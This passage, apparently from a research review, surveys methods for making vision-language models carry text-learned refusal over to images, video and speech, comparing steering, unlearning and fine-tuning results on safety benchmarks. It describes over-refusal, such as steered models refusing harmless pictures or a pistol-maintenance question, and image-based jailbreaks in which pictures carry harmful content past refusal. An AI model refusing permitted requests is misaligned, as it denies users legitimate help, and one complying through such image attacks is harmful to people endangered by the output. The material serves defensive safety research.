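The first term pushes the request towards refusal, and the second limits that push, because going too far could damage the model's ability to write a coherent answer. The loss falls from 2.01 at δ = −4 to 0.35 at the boundary, reaches its minimum of 0.20 about 1.2 units beyond it, and rises to 0.81 at δ = 4. For harmless requests with images, other terms penalise any change in the individual states and in the mean and variance of each batch.

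This method differs from both marginal matching and TGA's paired matching. Like class-conditional matching, it uses labels to treat the two classes differently, but it only requires harmful pictures to fall on the correct side of the boundary, not to have the same distribution as harmful text. This requirement is much weaker, and 200 requests in both versions were enough for training.

After training, the four open models refused an average of 99.81% of 772 held-out harmful requests from the same benchmark. Their scores on two general tests of image understanding fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%. Training only the connector between the image encoder and the language model on the same 200 requests produced a refusal rate of 70.75%, and four existing corrections applied while the model runs produced rates of 56% to 63%.

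LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.62% of the 972 image requests (about six) in the first measurement, but 25.39% of the 772 held-out ones (about 196) before training. The 772 are part of the 972, so the scoring must have differed. The size of the original gap is therefore uncertain, although a refusal rate above 99% after training is a large improvement from either starting point. In the final evaluation, the judge was also told to count an answer as a refusal if it merely describes the picture. LLaVA-NeXT's published examples after training do this, describing the picture and its caption but leaving out the requested instructions. These answers are safe, but they aren't quite the refusals that the model gives in text.

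Over-refusal appeared low, with the models refusing at most 3.33% of a set of harmless requests with images after training, compared with 1.67% before. But the published harmless examples concern economic growth and vaccination, which are far from borderline. On a different benchmark of everyday hazards, refusal rose from 23.75% to 75%, so the training generalised beyond its own kind of request, but only partly. Zhang and colleagues also exclude harms that exist only in images, because the training can only reactivate refusals the text model has already learned.

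### Text-only training that does protect image inputs

An earlier study, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this. The researchers took two finished LLaVA models and trained them further on text alone, without changing the image encoder or projector. Their method, textual unlearning, makes harmful answers to harmful questions less likely and refusals more likely, while keeping the model's answers to ordinary questions close to the originals.

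They then tested the models with attacks that combine text and images. In one set, the image carries much of the harmful content and the text asks for help with what the image shows. Harmful compliance, as scored by an automatic judge, fell from 75.69% to 7.52% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.86% to 2.08% in LLaVA-1.6. Three human raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, found a fall from 92% to 7.69% in LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed.

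| Further training of LLaVA-1.5 | Harmful compliance on this attack set | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 7.52% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on text with images | 28.47% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning to refuse, narrow image data | 61.11% | 13.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning to refuse, diverse image data | 7.86% | 14.3 hours |

The table doesn't show that text is a better training channel than images, because the image data used for unlearning was the small set from the fourth row, which contained only pictures of written instructions. Fine-tuning on more diverse image data did about as well as textual unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes images. Text is still easier to collect, and it took about a sixth of the time to train on.

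### Why the results differ

The studies put the harmful content in different places. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that in existing safety benchmarks, the accompanying text often reveals the picture's risky content. A model can then refuse based on the text alone, so success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that refusal transfers from text to images. In the TGA study, the harmful content was in the picture, and the instruction to describe the picture did not reveal it.

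This probably explains part of the success of textual unlearning, especially on attacks that spell out the harmful question in words. It doesn't explain all of it. In the image-based attacks, some text prompts hint at a crime, but others ask only how to make the objects shown, without naming them. If leaked content were the whole explanation, models should have kept complying with the second kind. The published results don't separate the two kinds, so it is hard to say how much protection remains when the text is harmless.

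Unlearning also acts at a different point from ordinary refusal training. Refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer to a harmful request, which depends on recognising the request from its initial representation. Unlearning penalises the harmful answer itself, which is always text, whatever channel the request came from. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which the model starts to name the drug equipment in a picture, then breaks off and declines. Naming the objects put the picture's content into words, where training on text could take effect. Unlearning on text can therefore carry over to images even if the model represents text and image requests differently when it first reads them.

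The same mechanism would do little in the TGA study, where naming the gun completes the task and counts as a failure. Textual unlearning doesn't train a model to avoid such descriptions, because they don't resemble the harmful answers in its dataset. A model could therefore do badly on TGA's measure but well on the unlearning study's, and such a model would be better for most users.

A less favourable explanation is that unlearning made the models refuse anything worded like an attack. The tests of ordinary performance would not reveal this, because they used short factual questions about images. Researchers could ask the same model to explain how to make the objects in a picture, with bread or furniture in some pictures and weapons in others. If it answered for the bread and furniture but refused for the weapons, it must be using the picture.

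The TGA study includes unlearning in its comparisons, but only the version trained on text with images. In the tests on LLaVA-1.5, that version left compliance almost four times as high as the text-only version did. The text-only version therefore still needs to be tested on pictures whose accompanying text reveals nothing about them, using requests for harmful help instead of requests for descriptions.

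## Images and video: correcting the average shift from text

D'Incà and colleagues' method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), uses no harmful requests with images, whereas MMALIGNER needed 200 to repair refusal. MARS computes a refusal direction from written requests and adjusts the model's internal states along it when the input is an image or a video, without changing any weights. This is difficult because images differ from text in ways unrelated to harm, and part of that difference lies along the refusal direction.

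### Steering images with a direction learned from text

D'Incà and colleagues start from 100 malicious and 100 ordinary written instructions. Let u be the resulting refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let Z·u be the score of a state Z along it. The simplest form of steering is

new Z = Z + α × (Z·u) × u

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a score of 2 becomes 4 and a score of −2 becomes −4, so the formula pushes each state further in the direction it already leans.

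They tried this on Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, asking each model to caption harmful and harmless pictures. At the great majority of layers, the steered models refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones. They computed the direction from text alone, so it must carry some information about harm in pictures.

The models also refused many harmless pictures. Steering at layer 10 made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of them. A larger α generally increased refusals of both harmful and harmless inputs, but Gemma 3 was already less safe at α = 2.

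This happened because image states had high positive scores whatever the picture showed, most clearly in Gemma 3, so the formula pushed nearly all of them towards refusal. Without steering, Gemma 3 refuses only 0.1% of harmless pictures despite these scores. This fits MMALIGNER's evidence that text and images share a refusal direction but have different thresholds along it.

### The correction, step by step

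MARS replaces the simple formula with the following procedure:

1. Run the model on 128 randomly coloured images and average the resulting states to get m. These images have no subject matter, so m should capture what any image adds, and nothing about harm.
2. Subtract m from the state of the actual input, giving C = Z − m. This is called centring.
3. Compute the score C·u. If it is zero or negative, leave the state alone.
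4. If the score is positive, move the state along u by the distance from C to the nearer of two averages, one for written requests the model refused and one for those it answered. The limit is meant to keep the state within the region that the text examples cover.

The layer is chosen beforehand, using only text and m. Each layer's score is the sum of three measures: how well its refusal direction agrees with one computed from a second set of requests, how accurately those requests can be classified by their nearest average, and how far the harmless ones lie on the correct side of the midpoint. In all five models tested, the chosen layer was between 22 and 26.

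The length of the step in this procedure doesn't depend on the score, so a state that scores just above zero moves as far as one that scores well above it. The sign of the score therefore acts as a classifier, and MARS treats an input as harmful if it scores higher than the average coloured image.

### Results on images and video

The table shows the share of harmless and harmful pictures that each model refused to caption, and its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images.

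| Model | Refused, unmodified (harmless / harmful) | Refused, MARS without centring | Refused, full MARS | MMMU-Pro, unmodified → full MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
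| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

Centring clearly helped Molmo2 and InternVL, which otherwise refused most pictures, harmless or harmful. The benefit is less clear for the two Qwen models. In Qwen3-VL, centring acted mainly like a higher threshold for refusing. It reduced refusals of harmless pictures by 12.6 percentage points and refusals of harmful ones by 19.4, which narrowed the gap between the two rates.

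D'Incà and colleagues describe the effect on Qwen3.5 as modest over-refusal, but the model lost almost a third of its correct answers on MMMU-Pro. Its score was about as low without centring (25.8%), so centring was not the cause. The loss was not apparent from the refusal rate on harmless captions, which was 0.6%.

As in the TGA study, captioning is a doubtful test of safety. A second benchmark, HADES, is closer to misuse, because the picture shows a harmful activity along with some written words and the prompt asks only how to perform the activity in the image. Refusal rates rose from 17–65% to 59–99.5%. The experiments don't include the same question about harmless activities, so some of the extra refusals may be a response to the question's wording rather than to the image.

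Steering raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on HADES from 62.0% to 98.3%. A separate safety classifier judged 92.0% of its answers safe before steering and 99.6% afterwards, so counting refusals makes the improvement in safety look much larger than it was.

For video, D'Incà and colleagues tested the models on harmful clips, each with an innocuous prompt. Steering raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, Qwen3.5's from 26.2% to 78.2% and Molmo2's from 28.8% to 69.2%, but InternVL's only from 4.7% to 11.9%. MARS used no video data, so both the text direction and the centring carried over to video. *V-DEAL* (2026) offers an explanation for the size of the gains: harmful video raises a model's score along a refusal direction, but too weakly to produce reliable refusal, which leaves a signal for steering to amplify.

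The study does not report a refusal rate for harmless videos. Some of the extra refusals are also debatable. In one published example, the clip apparently shows someone shooting a bird, and Molmo2 goes from describing how hunters do this to refusing to answer.

MARS depends on the model having learned to refuse in text. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions. A direction computed from those 33 raised its refusal rate on HADES by 32.1 points, a smaller gain than in any of the newer models.

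### What subtracting a mean can repair

Suppose harmless text scores −1 along the refusal direction, harmful text scores +1, and steering makes the model refuse any input that scores above 0. If every image adds 3, harmless images score +2 and harmful ones +4, so the model refuses both. A coloured image with no content scores 3. Subtracting that score from every image's score puts harmless images back at −1 and harmful ones at +1, so the model refuses only the harmful ones.

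Centring matches only the first moment of the two distributions, that is, the mean. Subtracting a constant moves all the images together, so it can't change how widely they are spread or how far apart the two classes are. If images add b₀ to harmless content and b₁ to harmful content, the distance between the classes is

(1 + b₁) − (−1 + b₀) = 2 + b₁ − b₀

whatever constant we subtract.

If images add 3 to harmless content but only 1 to harmful content, both classes score +2. Subtracting 3 moves both to −1, so the model answers every harmful request, while subtracting 1 moves both to +1, so it refuses every harmless one. If half the requests in each channel are harmful, subtracting 2 matches the mean image score to the mean text score, but both classes still have the same score. If images still add 3 to harmless content but add nothing to harmful content, harmful images score +1 and harmless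 ones +2, so subtracting any constant that makes the model refuse the harmful images makes it refuse the harmless ones too.

The two shifts needn't be equal for centring to work. If c is the score of the average coloured image, the decisions are correct as long as

b₀ − 1 < c < b₁ + 1

Coloured images have to score higher than harmless pictures and lower than harmful ones. They might not, because a coloured rectangle is also a harmless picture. The low over-refusal in the table suggests that this ordering mostly held for those captioning tasks.

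Coloured images have one advantage over real photographs for estimating the shift, because their mean score doesn't depend on how many requests are harmful. Photographs bring back the label-shift problem. Suppose harmless text requests score −1 and harmful ones score 1, and half the text sample is harmful, so its mean is 0. If every image adds 3 and only 5% of the photographs are harmful, the photographs have a mean of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.1. Subtracting 2.1 instead of 3 leaves harmless photographs at −0.1, almost at the threshold of 0.

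### Whether harmful and harmless images shift alike

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the model's internal state for each request with and without its picture. They measured what fraction of the change pointed from the states for requests the model refused towards the states for harmful requests it answered. This fraction tended to exceed 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and to stay below 0.1 for benign ones.

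Part of this result follows from the method, because the direction is computed by sorting harmful requests by outcome. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Wei and colleagues covered harmful pictures with varying amounts of noise. The clearer the picture, the larger the shift and the more often the model complied. Measuring the shift with a picture without content would therefore underestimate the shift that a harmful picture causes.

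*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, by Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), helps reconcile this with the success of centring. In five models at three layers each, the average shifts from benign and from jailbreak images pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, where they examined size most closely, jailbreak images produced larger shifts than benign ones. The same direction may therefore work for correcting both kinds of image, but the size of the correction will have to vary.

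Harmful and harmless requests can also move closer together. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places average harmless text at 0 and average harmful text at 1 along the refusal direction. In Qwen3-VL, benign requests to locate things in images averaged 0.15 and harmful ones averaged 0.23. Some of these harmful requests may be less plainly harmful than the written ones, so the image may not cause all of the narrowing. But centring would leave the gap at 0.08, and any sizeable spread within each class would cause many errors.

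Whether a blank image makes a model refuse more or less depends on the model. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to written requests in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Qwen3-VL refused about 30 percentage points more of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while Pixtral-12B's harmful-compliance rate rose from 48% to 81%. The image's colour and size also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more with a black image than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL refused 16 points more with a large white image than with a small one. Averaging over many colours should correct for colour, and MARS gave similar results with 8 coloured images and with 128. It doesn't correct for size unless the coloured images are also about the size of the pictures that users send.

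### CMRM: the shift from a meaningless image

MARS was not the first method to treat the fault as a shift caused by the image. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), which estimates the shift by running the same written request with and without a meaningless image:

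corrected state = state with the real image + α × (state with text alone − state with text and a meaningless image)

The sample-level version computes this difference separately for each request. The dataset-level version uses a single vector, the first principal component of the differences over a set of example requests. Neither version needs harm labels, though the example requests were mostly malicious.

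But the dataset-level version uses a principal component, which may capture how the shift varies between requests more than the shift they share. The usual calculation subtracts the mean difference and then finds the direction in which the differences vary most. If every image caused exactly the same shift, subtracting the mean would leave zero for every request.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the dataset-level version of CMRM reduced unsafe answers on one safety benchmark from 61.53% to 5.41%, and the sample-level version reduced them to 3.15%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell by about two points. The safety benchmark suits the method because the harmful request is entirely in the text and the picture is benign. The same requests produced 56.87% unsafe answers with a blank image, nearly as many as with the real one, but only 1.91% with no image. With a blank image and α = 1, the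 sample-level formula gives back the text-only state. The results therefore show that CMRM can stop a picture from interfering with refusal of harmful text, but not that it helps a model refuse harm shown in a picture.

*Two Birds, One Projection* (2026) also estimates the effect with a blank image and assumes that it is consistent across inputs.

### ShiftDC: the shift from a caption

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, compared each image with a caption instead. They found a shift in the opposite direction from the one in Gemma 3. A classifier trained on the internal states for text classified about 95% of harmless image requests as safe, but also about 70% of harmful ones. They used LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are much older than Gemma 3, and the blank-image experiments make it plausible that the direction of the shift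 differs between models.

Their method, ShiftDC, has the model write a caption for the picture, replaces the picture with the caption, and takes the difference between the two internal states. It then removes only the part of this difference that lies along the direction separating harmful from harmless text. If s is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

corrected state = image state − ((image state − caption state)·s) × s

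Multiplying both sides by s shows that the corrected state has exactly the same score as the caption. The correction doesn't change anything at right angles to s, which includes most of the visual detail.

ShiftDC can correct the case where centring fails. If harmless images shift by 3 and harmful ones by 1, each image still returns to the score of its own caption, −1 or +1. ShiftDC is a form of paired matching, restricted to one direction and done while the model runs. But the safety score reflects only what the caption mentions. ShiftDC also needs labelled text to find s (160 harmful and 160 harmless requests, with captions in place of pictures), and writing each caption takes extra time.

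On MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture rather than the prompt, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5's harmful-compliance rate from 70.5% to 43.6%. The rate fell from 78.3% to 7.2% for illegal activity but stayed above 97% for legal, financial and health advice. The model also complied with most of the written versions of those advice requests, so it had little refusal to transfer. Scores on two tests of general visual ability hardly changed. Replacing the pictures with captions gave a compliance rate of 48.8% and reduced visual ability more, which supports keeping the rest of the image state.

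Correcting a single direction may not be enough for every model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) finds that about five directions account for safety in text, while safety for images needs at least 50.

### Independent comparisons

Wei and colleagues tested both methods and their own, JRS-Rem, which subtracts the shift towards harmful requests that the model answered, but only when that shift is large. JRS-Rem needs 50 harmful image requests that the model answered and 50 that it refused. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with harmful requests stated in the text, along with a related picture and written keywords.

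| Measure | No correction | CMRM | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, HADES | 84.9% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 12.4% |
| Harmful compliance, MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 48.7% | 45.7% | 11.7% |
| ScienceQA accuracy | 64.0% | 45.2% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| MM-Vet score (general visual ability) | 32.1 | 15.3 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

CMRM reduced ordinary performance far more here than Liu and colleagues reported. JRS-Rem's developers ran this comparison against rival methods, and they computed JRS-Rem's direction from HADES requests that they left out of the test. The ranking also varies by model. On ShareGPT4V, CMRM reduced compliance on MM-SafetyBench from 73.1% to 12.3%, slightly better than ShiftDC's 16.6%.

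Yin and colleagues compared several directions using corrections of equal size. Unlike CMRM, their "CMRM-like" correction uses a refusal direction from text. Their average shift from benign images is closer to both CMRM and centring. Subtracting this shift at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals of harmful image requests from 15.9% to 61.9%, while an equally large change in a random direction had no effect. Subtracting the shift worked better than the random change in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer. But the shifts in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost at right angles to each other, and neither worked in the other model, so developers would have to estimate the shift for each model.

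Yin and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, as the MARS and ShiftDC experiments did. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average gain from subtracting the shift fell from about 41 percentage points to 8, because the judge counted most answers as refusals even without the correction.

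## Requests that are harmful only when picture and text are combined

Asking how to serve a dish is harmless when the attached photograph shows fresh food and harmful when it shows spoiled food. Asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* to show that whether a request is harmful can depend on the picture and text together. The methods in the last two sections try to make a model refuse a picture if it would refuse the same content in writing. They have no refusal to transfer in this case, because neither the photograph nor the question deserves refusal on its own.

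*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of such requests with 167 handwritten cases. The best response is often a warning, so SIUO scores answers for usefulness as well as safety. Such cases are hard to produce, and GPT-4o and human reviewers produced only 102 more from 2,000 photographs. GPT-4V, the best of the 15 models tested at the time, answered 53% of the handwritten cases safely.

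### Why matching each channel to text is not enough

Suppose half of all photographs show spoiled food, and half of all questions ask how to serve the dish. No request is harmful if the serving questions come only with fresh food, but half of all requests are harmful if they come only with spoiled food. The photographs and the questions each have the same distribution in both cases, so we can't determine how many requests are harmful, or which ones, by matching either distribution to text. Class-conditional matching of the separate parts doesn't help, because each part is harmless on its own.

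If the four combinations of photograph and question are equally common and only one is harmful, any rule that uses only the photograph or only the question is wrong on at least 25% of requests. Such a rule is no more accurate than a model that never refuses, which is wrong only on the 25% of requests that are harmful.

If the matching were perfect, a photograph would produce exactly the same vectors as its caption, and the model would process "a plate of spoiled food" and "How should I serve this?" as if both were written. It would still have to combine two harmless sentences to recognize the harm. If the harmful examples in its refusal training all state the harm outright, that training may contain nothing similar, which is the problem of missing overlap again.

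Results for ShiftDC, which gives each picture the safety score of its own caption, are consistent with this. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested it on SIUO in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. It reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of unsafe answers only from 46.7% to 42.5%, and it raised InternVL2-8B's from 61.7% to 68.9%.

### Removing the clues from the text

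Hu and colleagues measured how often the text in four older benchmarks reveals the danger in the picture. A judge model assessed the picture-text pairs, then the text alone. In one benchmark, it judged 65.4% of the pairs harmful, and 65.0% of the texts harmful on their own. The difference was below one percentage point in all four.

VLSBench contains 2,241 pairs of a picture and a harmless text. Language models wrote harmful questions related to the pictures, and GPT-4o then reworded each question so that it no longer revealed the danger. Many of the pictures show something dangerous, such as a gun or drugs, so VLSBench is less demanding than SIUO, where the picture is harmless too.

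Fine-tuning on written refusals alone raised the rate of safe answers above 95% on the older benchmarks, about as high as training on pictures with text. On VLSBench, it produced a lower rate than training on pictures with text. Hu and colleagues also repeated the textual unlearning described in the section on images. Their version of LLaVA-1.5-7B kept repeating itself and scored zero on two tests of general ability, whereas the original study had found hardly any loss of ability.

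### Seventeen models on 8,187 pairs

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark presented at ICLR, covered the possible combinations more systematically. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote short descriptions of scenes related to 15 categories of harm, and the researchers used them to search 3.6 billion web images. For each image they kept, Gemini wrote questions intended to be safe, borderline or unsafe. A borderline request touches on a harmful subject for information or education. Annotators, usually three per item, then labelled the text alone and the text and image together, and one researcher labelled the images. Of the 27 possible combinations of the three labels, 17 occurred.

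The main task was to classify each pair of picture and text as safe, borderline or unsafe, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For the five models whose results Palaskar and colleagues break down, accuracy was about 90% when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% when only the combination was unsafe. The agreement statistics suggest that there were only about 40 requests of this last kind, so those lower accuracies are each uncertain by up to 15 percentage points, but the drop from 90% is still far too large to be chance.

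All seventeen models did a simpler version of the task, in which borderline pairs counted as safe. The best F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms, was 74.6%, compared with 91% for individual annotators. The models came out between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Palaskar and colleagues also tested the picture and the text separately. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both parts correctly, so they conclude that it understood the parts but failed to combine them. This is plausible, but a correct label doesn't prove understanding, since a model that overlooks the mould on a dish will also label the photograph safe. The 34% is a share of all errors, including those where the model confused borderline pairs with unsafe ones.

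Instructing a model to be more careful is a poor remedy. When instructed to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe picture-text pairs but also 62.4% of borderline ones. When instructed to be helpful, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%, respectively.

### Cross-modal safety drift

A picture can give harmless text a harmful meaning. Xiao and colleagues call the resulting loss of safety cross-modal safety drift. In their pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests with explicitly harmful text, but to only 53.3% when the harm depended on the picture. They then made three observations about the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

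*Explicit wording strengthens the refusal signal.* The researchers paired each of 300 pictures with two versions of the same question, one naming the harmful activity and one referring only to the activity shown. The two versions had similar positions along an axis for content, but the explicit one lay much further along the refusal direction. The pictures themselves showed the harm, so the experiment didn't test pairs in which each part is harmless on its own.

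*Risky details in pictures receive little attention.* In the layers where refusal arises, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention paid to text, while risky parts of pictures received 2.98% of the attention paid to images. These shares are hard to compare because they depend partly on how much of the input the harmful part takes up. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a six-word request would receive 17%, and a detail covering 3% of a picture would receive 3%.

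*Directions from harmful text can restore refusal.* At each layer, the researchers computed

v = mean state on harmful text the model refuses − mean state on risky pairs it answers

Adding v to a model's states made it more likely to refuse risky pairs, but generally also made it more likely to refuse harmless questions about pictures. The effect was much more selective at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 15 in Gemma 3, a few layers before refusal arises.

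### Training the direction

Safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT) starts from the vector whose effects on risky picture-text pairs and on harmless questions differ most. It then trains this vector while keeping the model's weights fixed. Two loss terms preserve the vector's effect on risky pairs, one in the later layers and one in the probability of refusing. For harmless questions, two other terms penalise changes in the later layers and in the output. The training data were 300 pairs from VLSBench and 217 ordinary questions from MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability. SRT therefore needs risky pictures, unlike the text-only steering in the previous section.

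The table shows unsafe responses before and after SRT. The HoliSafe column covers pairs in which both parts are harmless.

| Model | SIUO | HoliSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% → 19.8% | 56.7% → 19.4% | 34.1% → 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% → 23.4% | 82.2% → 21.6% | 69.4% → 3.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7% → 41.3% | 79.5% → 13.4% | 76.4% → 15.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% → 31.1% | 91.1% → 21.9% | 89.2% → 11.7% |

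The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 33.7% to 61.0% in Gemma 3, so more refusals alone don't explain the improvement.

It is less clear how often SRT causes over-refusal. Scores on MM-Vet hardly changed, but SRT's training included those questions. Two other general tests are better evidence, and Qwen3-VL's scores on them fell by about 1% or less. However, all three tests consist of ordinary questions about images, so they don't measure whether the model will still describe a spoiled dish or explain how to dispose of it. In one published example, the steered model refuses to help swap pistol parts, even for maintenance, which some users would reasonably consider over-refusal.

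Gemma 3 also had a trade-off between safety and MM-Vet score. The untrained direction left only 11.4% of SIUO answers unsafe but reduced the MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0. Training the direction brought the score back to 62.3 but raised the share of unsafe answers to 23.4%.

### Does the model form the combined meaning?

A model could fail on these requests because it represents the combined meaning of the picture and text but doesn't connect it to refusal, or because it never represents that meaning at all. Steering can strengthen a weak connection between the meaning and refusal, but it can't amplify a meaning the model hasn't represented.

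Xiao and colleagues examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 63%, the model responded to the risky element without raising a safety concern, and in 37% it seemed not to notice the element. In the larger group, the model may have recognized the danger and still not refused, or it may have mentioned the risky element without understanding that it was dangerous. For example, when asked for a slogan for a live-streamed eating challenge, the model wrote about eating 1,000 burgers in 24 hours. It had evidently used the picture, but it may not have represented the plan as dangerous.

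A different case is better evidence that the model can work out the combined meaning of a picture and a question. A user asked how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the photograph showed that the friend had only one. The unmodified model wrote a cheerful invitation, but with SRT it pointed out the problem. SRT adds the same vector to every request, so the model must have learned about the friend's hand from the picture. But SRT also increased attention to risky parts of pictures, so the model may have combined the picture and the question only because of the steering.

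Zhang and colleagues tested whether unsteered models represent the combined meaning of a picture and its text. They found that pictures alone could predict the labels in all five public benchmarks they examined, so they built groups of four requests by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with a request for a description and a request for action. Only the request for action in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture or only the text can rank it as the most unsafe in at most half of the groups. A linear classifier using activations from a middle layer did so in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2.

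But a classifier reached 93.0% and 85.9% using separate runs of the model for the picture and the text. It could do this by adding a score for how hazardous the scene is to a score for whether the request calls for action. The unsafe request would then have the highest total, even though neither the model nor the classifier had combined the meaning of the picture with that of the text.

A stricter test would use cases that no additive rule can classify correctly. For example, going is dangerous at a red light, and stopping suddenly is dangerous at a green light. An additive rule would need red + go and green + stop to score above its threshold, and red + stop and green + go to score below it. This is impossible because the first two scores have the same total as the last two.

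In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether a picture and request were safe together, rather than testing whether the models would refuse. They used pairs of requests that differ in one word or in part of the picture. For example, with a photograph of a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. The table shows how often each model classified both versions correctly.

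| Model | One word changed (57 pairs) | Picture changed (60 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43 | 25 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30 | 25 |

Tossing a coin for each request would get about 15 of the 60 picture pairs right. The models misjudged most of these pairs even when they only had to assess safety, so a missing connection between judging safety and refusing can't explain the errors. The low accuracy in VLSU supports this conclusion, because it also came from direct classification.

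Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then tested whether the models held a correct judgment internally even when their verdict was wrong. They swapped internal states between the two versions of a request that the model had classified correctly. In the earlier layers, swapping the states for the changed part of the picture altered the verdict. From layer 44 of 64 in Qwen, 18 of 28 in InternVL and 26 of 48 in Gemma, only the last token's state had much effect. At those layers, a direction separating safe from unsafe requests predicted each model's own verdict with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.995, but its AUROC for the correct label levelled off at 0.75 to 0.82. The last token's state therefore reflected the models' mistakes and showed no sign of a correct judgment that they had ignored. The study examined only one direction at one position, so a correct judgment could still exist elsewhere.

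Some models do better when they are asked to work through the parts in turn. Palaskar and colleagues asked models to describe the picture, summarise the text and then assess the two together. This raised GPT-4o's F1 score on the three-way task from 45.8% to 54.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 42.3% to 51.4%, but changed the scores of three stronger models by about one point or less. The weaker models evidently had some ability they didn't use by default.

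Both explanations probably apply, but to different requests. When the picture shows something dangerous, the main problem seems to be that recognizing the danger doesn't lead to refusal. Models name the gun and answer anyway, and SRT removes most of the failures on VLSBench. A version of SRT trained on SIUO left only 3.2% of Qwen3-VL's VLSBench answers unsafe, so the improvement doesn't come only from training on VLSBench. When the picture and text are each harmless, models often seem not to form the combined meaning. They give wrong verdicts when asked directly, and SRT leaves 20% to 41% of SIUO answers unsafe.

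A more decisive experiment would ask each model whether a request is safe and, in a separate conversation, have it respond to the same request. If a model recognized the request as harmful but still gave a harmful answer, that would indicate that it understood the combined meaning but didn't connect it to refusal. A wrong judgment would suggest that the model had missed the combined meaning. The first result would call for some caution, because asking about safety may itself prompt the model to combine the picture and the text. Reading the model's internal states during its ordinary reply, with cases like the traffic lights, would show whether it also combines them without being asked about safety.

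## Speech: refusal inherited from the text model

The simplest way to carry refusal from text to speech is to turn the speech into text. A speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribes what the user said, and an ordinary language model responds to the transcript. Because the language model receives only text, this method doesn't require speech and text to have similar representations.

### What a transcript keeps and loses

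Such a pipeline can make a wrong decision in two ways. The text model may misjudge the user's exact words, or the recogniser may mishear something that changes the decision. So

target error ≤ text error + P(transcription changes the decision)

This is the earlier inequality for paired requests, with the user's exact words and the machine's transcript as the pair. The text error is the model's error on the exact words.

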